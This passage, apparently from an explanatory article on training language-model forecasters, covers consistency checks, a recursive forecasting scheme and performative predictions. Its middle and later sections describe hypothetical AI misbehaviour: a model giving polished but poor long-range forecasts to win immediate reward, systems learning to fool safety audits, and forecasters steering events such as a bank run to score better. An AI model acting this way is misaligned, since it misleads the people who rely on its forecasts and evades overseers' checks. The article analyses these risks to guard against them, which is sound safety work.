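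Forecasting practice seems to have taught the model something general about how much confidence to state. But as in the earlier experiments, stating lower confidence on every question might have been enough to produce this improvement.

### Looking for contradictions

Nobody can score a forecast for 2028 yet, but we can check whether a model's forecasts contradict one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts the chance of Donald Trump being elected president at 50% and the chance of someone else being elected at 70%. The two should add up to 100%. If the model had to trade at those prices, you could sell it a $1 bet on each outcome, collect $1.20, and pay out only $1 whoever won. This guaranteed profit is called arbitrage.

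Their arbitrage measure is the guaranteed profit against an automated market that moves its prices as people trade. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, it is

−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The Trump example scores 0.043. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues count as just failing the check. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but those forecasts score 0.057 because a gap of a few points matters more near 0% or 100%.

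A second measure, called frequentist, compares the model with a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the future many times and counts how often each event happens. Such a forecaster would contradict itself only through sampling error. The measure is how many standard deviations the model's forecasts are from that benchmark.

Paleka and colleagues built ten consistency checks and applied them to 900 generated questions that resolve by 2028, arranged in 3,000 groups of related questions. The OpenForecaster researchers ran their model on this set. The main text of their paper reports that training made long-range forecasts 44% more consistent on the arbitrage measure and 19% more consistent on the frequentist one, but the paper's detailed results give overall gains of only 15% and 4%. The smaller figures are probably right, since the researchers repeat them in their blog post, *OpenForecaster*.

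| Check | Requirement | Change in arbitrage | Change in frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | −33% | −17% |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as A | −12% | +28% |
| Negation | A and its opposite add up to 100% | +46% | +37% |
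| All ten checks | | −15% | −4% |

(Negative numbers are improvements. The "and" and "or" checks also set a limit in the other direction.)

The model did clearly worse on negation, the simplest check. Before training, the average contradiction was about as large as in the Trump example. Afterward, it was as large as the contradiction between forecasts of 50% and 74%. The model might have learned to give low probabilities in general, because its guesses on open-ended questions are usually wrong. It could then give 35% to both an event and its opposite. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

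#### Why consistency isn't accuracy

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% never contradicts themselves, whatever the question.

Existing models that are more consistent tend to forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances of various one-day share price movements, and the ranking by consistency closely matched the ranking by Brier score (a correlation of 0.91). Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the frequentist measure of consistency and the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms. On questions generated from news, however, models that did better on the negation check had slightly worse Brier scores. Stronger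 models are probably both more consistent and more accurate, so these correlations don't show that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate.

The direct benefit is probably small. Correcting the Trump forecasts from 50% and 70% to 40% and 60% lowers the total of the two squared errors from 0.74 to 0.72 if Trump wins, and from 0.34 to 0.32 if he loses. That is an improvement of only 0.01 per question in either case, and the correction doesn't show whether 40% was a sensible forecast.

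Paleka and colleagues used a program that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Training for consistency alone can make a model less informative. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) penalized small models for every guaranteed profit that a simulated trader could make from their answers. Contradictions between statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended with a model that gave uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy. In a larger model with 7 billion weights, contradictions almost disappeared, but the model became nearly certain about most answers. Consistency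 checks are therefore useful for finding bad long-range forecasts, but passing them is weak evidence that a forecast is good.

### When the reward comes before the answer

A model might also be *able* to make good long-range forecasts but not do so when asked. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes an imaginary model called Requiem. In 2032, its forecasts for the next week or two are excellent. That August, its developers ask about the November election and get a polished, persuasive answer. Over the following weeks, events diverge from its reasoning, even on points that its short-range record suggests it should have gotten right.

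In this story, the problem arose because the developers scored Requiem's forecasts against outcomes only when the events resolved within about a month. For longer-range questions, a reward model graded the answers immediately. Requiem therefore learned to forecast accurately over short ranges, but over longer ranges it learned only to give impressive answers.

The story assumes that Requiem acts mainly to get reward soon. Nobody has shown that current forecasting models behave this way, and long-range forecasts could also be poor because of a lack of practice. If the model lacks skill, it needs better training, but if it has the skill and isn't using it, the developers need to change what it expects to be rewarded for.

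#### Scoring each forecast against the next one

Arun's proposal replaces one long forecast with a chain of short ones. For the November election, it works like this:

1. On August 7, the developers ask the model what it will predict on September 7 about its own October forecast.
2. On September 7, they ask what it will forecast on October 7. They score the August answer against this one.
3. On October 7, they ask who will win, and score the September answer against the reply.
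4. On November 7, the result is known, and they score the October answer against it.

The table shows an invented example in which the candidate wins. The last column shows what the reward would be if the developers scored every forecast against the result, as *AlphaBet* does.

| Date | Forecast | Scored against | Reward in the chain | Reward from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | 60% | September's 55% | −0.0025 | −0.16 |
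| September 7 | 55% | October's 70% | −0.0225 | −0.2025 |
| October 7 | 70% | The result | −0.09 | −0.09 |

In theory, the model scores best by giving its honest forecast at every step. Suppose that in September, by the model's estimate, an October debate is equally likely to move its forecast of a candidate's chance of winning to 80% or 40%. The September forecast with the smallest expected squared error against the October one is the average, 60%. If the October forecasts are honest, 60% is also the candidate's chance of winning. The October forecast is scored against the actual result, so an honest forecast has the best expected score in October, and therefore in September and then in August.

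The last step is essential because without it, the model could answer 50% every month and always predict its own forecasts perfectly. The scheme therefore can't be used for questions that never resolve. For a question that takes ten years to resolve, the model gets a reward every month, but most of these rewards come from comparing its forecasts only with other forecasts.

*Advancing Event Forecasting* similarly suggested scoring an early forecast against a later market price. Arun's version uses the model's own later forecast instead, so it also works for questions that have no market.

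#### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning has used the same idea for decades. In temporal-difference learning, a program improves its estimate of the outcome by using its own later estimates, instead of waiting for the end. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with Monte Carlo methods, which can update only after the whole sequence of events. *AlphaBet* uses the Monte Carlo approach.

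With no reward before the election and no discount for delay, the temporal-difference update is

new August estimate = August estimate + α × (September estimate − August estimate)

where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, the August estimate in the example moves from 60% to 59.5%.

The calculation is the same in both cases, but its purpose differs. Temporal-difference learning makes a program better at estimating. Arun mainly wants a model that can already forecast well to have a reason to do so, and hopes that explaining the scheme to it might be enough, even before any training.

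*Calibrating World Action Models* (2026), a robotics paper, warns that in temporal-difference learning, a program that learns from its own estimates on the same examples passes on its overfitting and becomes less calibrated. To prevent this, the researchers divide the examples in two, train a separate predictor on each half, and take the later estimates for each half from the other half's predictor. In forecasting, the equivalent would be to get the later forecast from a copy of the model that hasn't trained on the same event.

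#### What could go wrong

A small bias can build up along the chain. Suppose the model is biased toward optimism, so that each forecast is 2 points higher than the expected value of the next one. Over 12 monthly steps, this would make the first forecast 24 points too high. Arun notes that such a bias grows by a constant amount per step if the reward is the Brier score, but can grow exponentially with the log score. A bias that raises low forecasts by a tenth of their value at each step would turn 1% into about 10% over 24 monthly steps.

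Training should correct this kind of bias fairly quickly, as Arun argues. If forecasts typically move by about 10 points a month, a constant 2-point error becomes clear after about 100 comparisons, and each yearlong question provides 12. An error shared by all the forecasts is harder to catch. If the model overestimates a candidate's chances by 10 points every month, its forecasts are consistent with one another, and the mistake can't be detected until the election.

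The final reward also has to measure the right thing. In Arun's example, a model forecasts which method will be best at detecting misbehaving AI systems, and the developers judge the methods on test systems with deliberately planted faults. Training would then reward the model for recommending a method that works on the test systems, even if it would miss real misbehavior. The problem is worse if someone else could control the reward by the time the question resolves. A model asked whether AI systems will seize power might give the answer that those systems would reward. Arun recommends using the scheme only for questions that should resolve well before such a takeover could happen.

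Using the forecasts to train another AI system would add to the danger. If that system gets a reward whenever the forecaster predicts it will pass a future safety audit, the reward encourages it to learn how to fool the audit.

The model must also believe that the developers will score it as promised. If it thinks the question is only a test, or that nobody will score its answer in September, it may go back to giving answers that look good immediately. Developers would therefore need a record of keeping such promises. The scheme also does not motivate a model that wants something other than reward, such as the approval of the person asking.

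One reader of the forum copy of Arun's post suggested instead training the model on questions about past events not covered in its original training text, if necessary by using a vintage model (one trained only on older text). This would give the model both practice at long-range questions and an incentive to answer them well. The model might still behave differently on real questions about the future if it could distinguish them from the training questions.

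The post proposing recursive forecasting reports no experiment, and no published test of it seems to exist. *AlphaBet*'s collection of events with several forecast dates would be well suited to comparing the chain with rewards based on the final outcome. That comparison would show whether the chain teaches forecasting well, but not whether it changes the behavior of a model like Requiem.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

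Every scoring rule discussed so far assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. That assumption holds for past events, but a forecast that many people read and trust can change what they do.

Suppose depositors follow a well-known model's forecasts about a bank. If the model puts the chance of failure below 30%, few people withdraw their money and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. Otherwise, there is a run and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be perfectly calibrated. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such forecasts self-fulfilling because each one matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is published.

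The expected Brier loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. The second loss is lower because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than an unlikely one. A model optimized only for this score would publish 99% and cause the run, and calibration checks would not detect a problem.

The score can also stop rewarding honesty when forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose a candidate's donors follow the forecasts, so that the chance of winning is 20% plus half of whatever the model publishes. Only a forecast of 40% matches the chance it produces, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A forecast of 0% has a lower expected loss, 0.20, even though it is wrong, because the candidate would still have a 20% chance of winning.

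Arun describes a case in which several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company concludes that going slowly alone would achieve nothing, so they all speed up, and the forecast comes true mainly because the companies read it.

Training on the outcomes of past events doesn't reward a model for influencing events, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains how a model could come to do so anyway. A model that learned to pursue a good score in training might keep doing so after release, when it can take into account that its forecasts have effects. Competition could also favor models that influence events, since customers prefer forecasters with good records and won't necessarily know how those records were achieved.

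Several remedies exist in theory. The 2023 paper gives scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-fulfilling one. These rules would fix the election example, where the model gains by publishing 0%, but they wouldn't settle the bank example, because 5% and 99% are both self-fulfilling.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes rewarding each of two competing forecasters with its own score minus the other's. Both face the same outcome, so if they know the same things, neither gains an advantage by making it more predictable, for example by causing a bank run. But if each expects the other to forecast a 99% chance of a run and expects depositors to panic, forecasting 99% may still be the best choice for both.

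Another option is to specify the reaction in the question, for example by asking how likely the bank is to fail if depositors withdraw a tenth of their money. The forecast then can't change the answer by affecting how much they withdraw. But the person asking has to anticipate the relevant reactions, and only the forecast for the reaction that occurs can be scored.

Arun also mentions asking what would happen if the forecast didn't exist, or building a model that ignores its own influence on people, but says both ideas have problems. Once a forecast is public, nobody can observe the world without it. To score forecasts about that world, developers would have to keep some of them secret until the questions resolved, and nobody could use them in the meantime.
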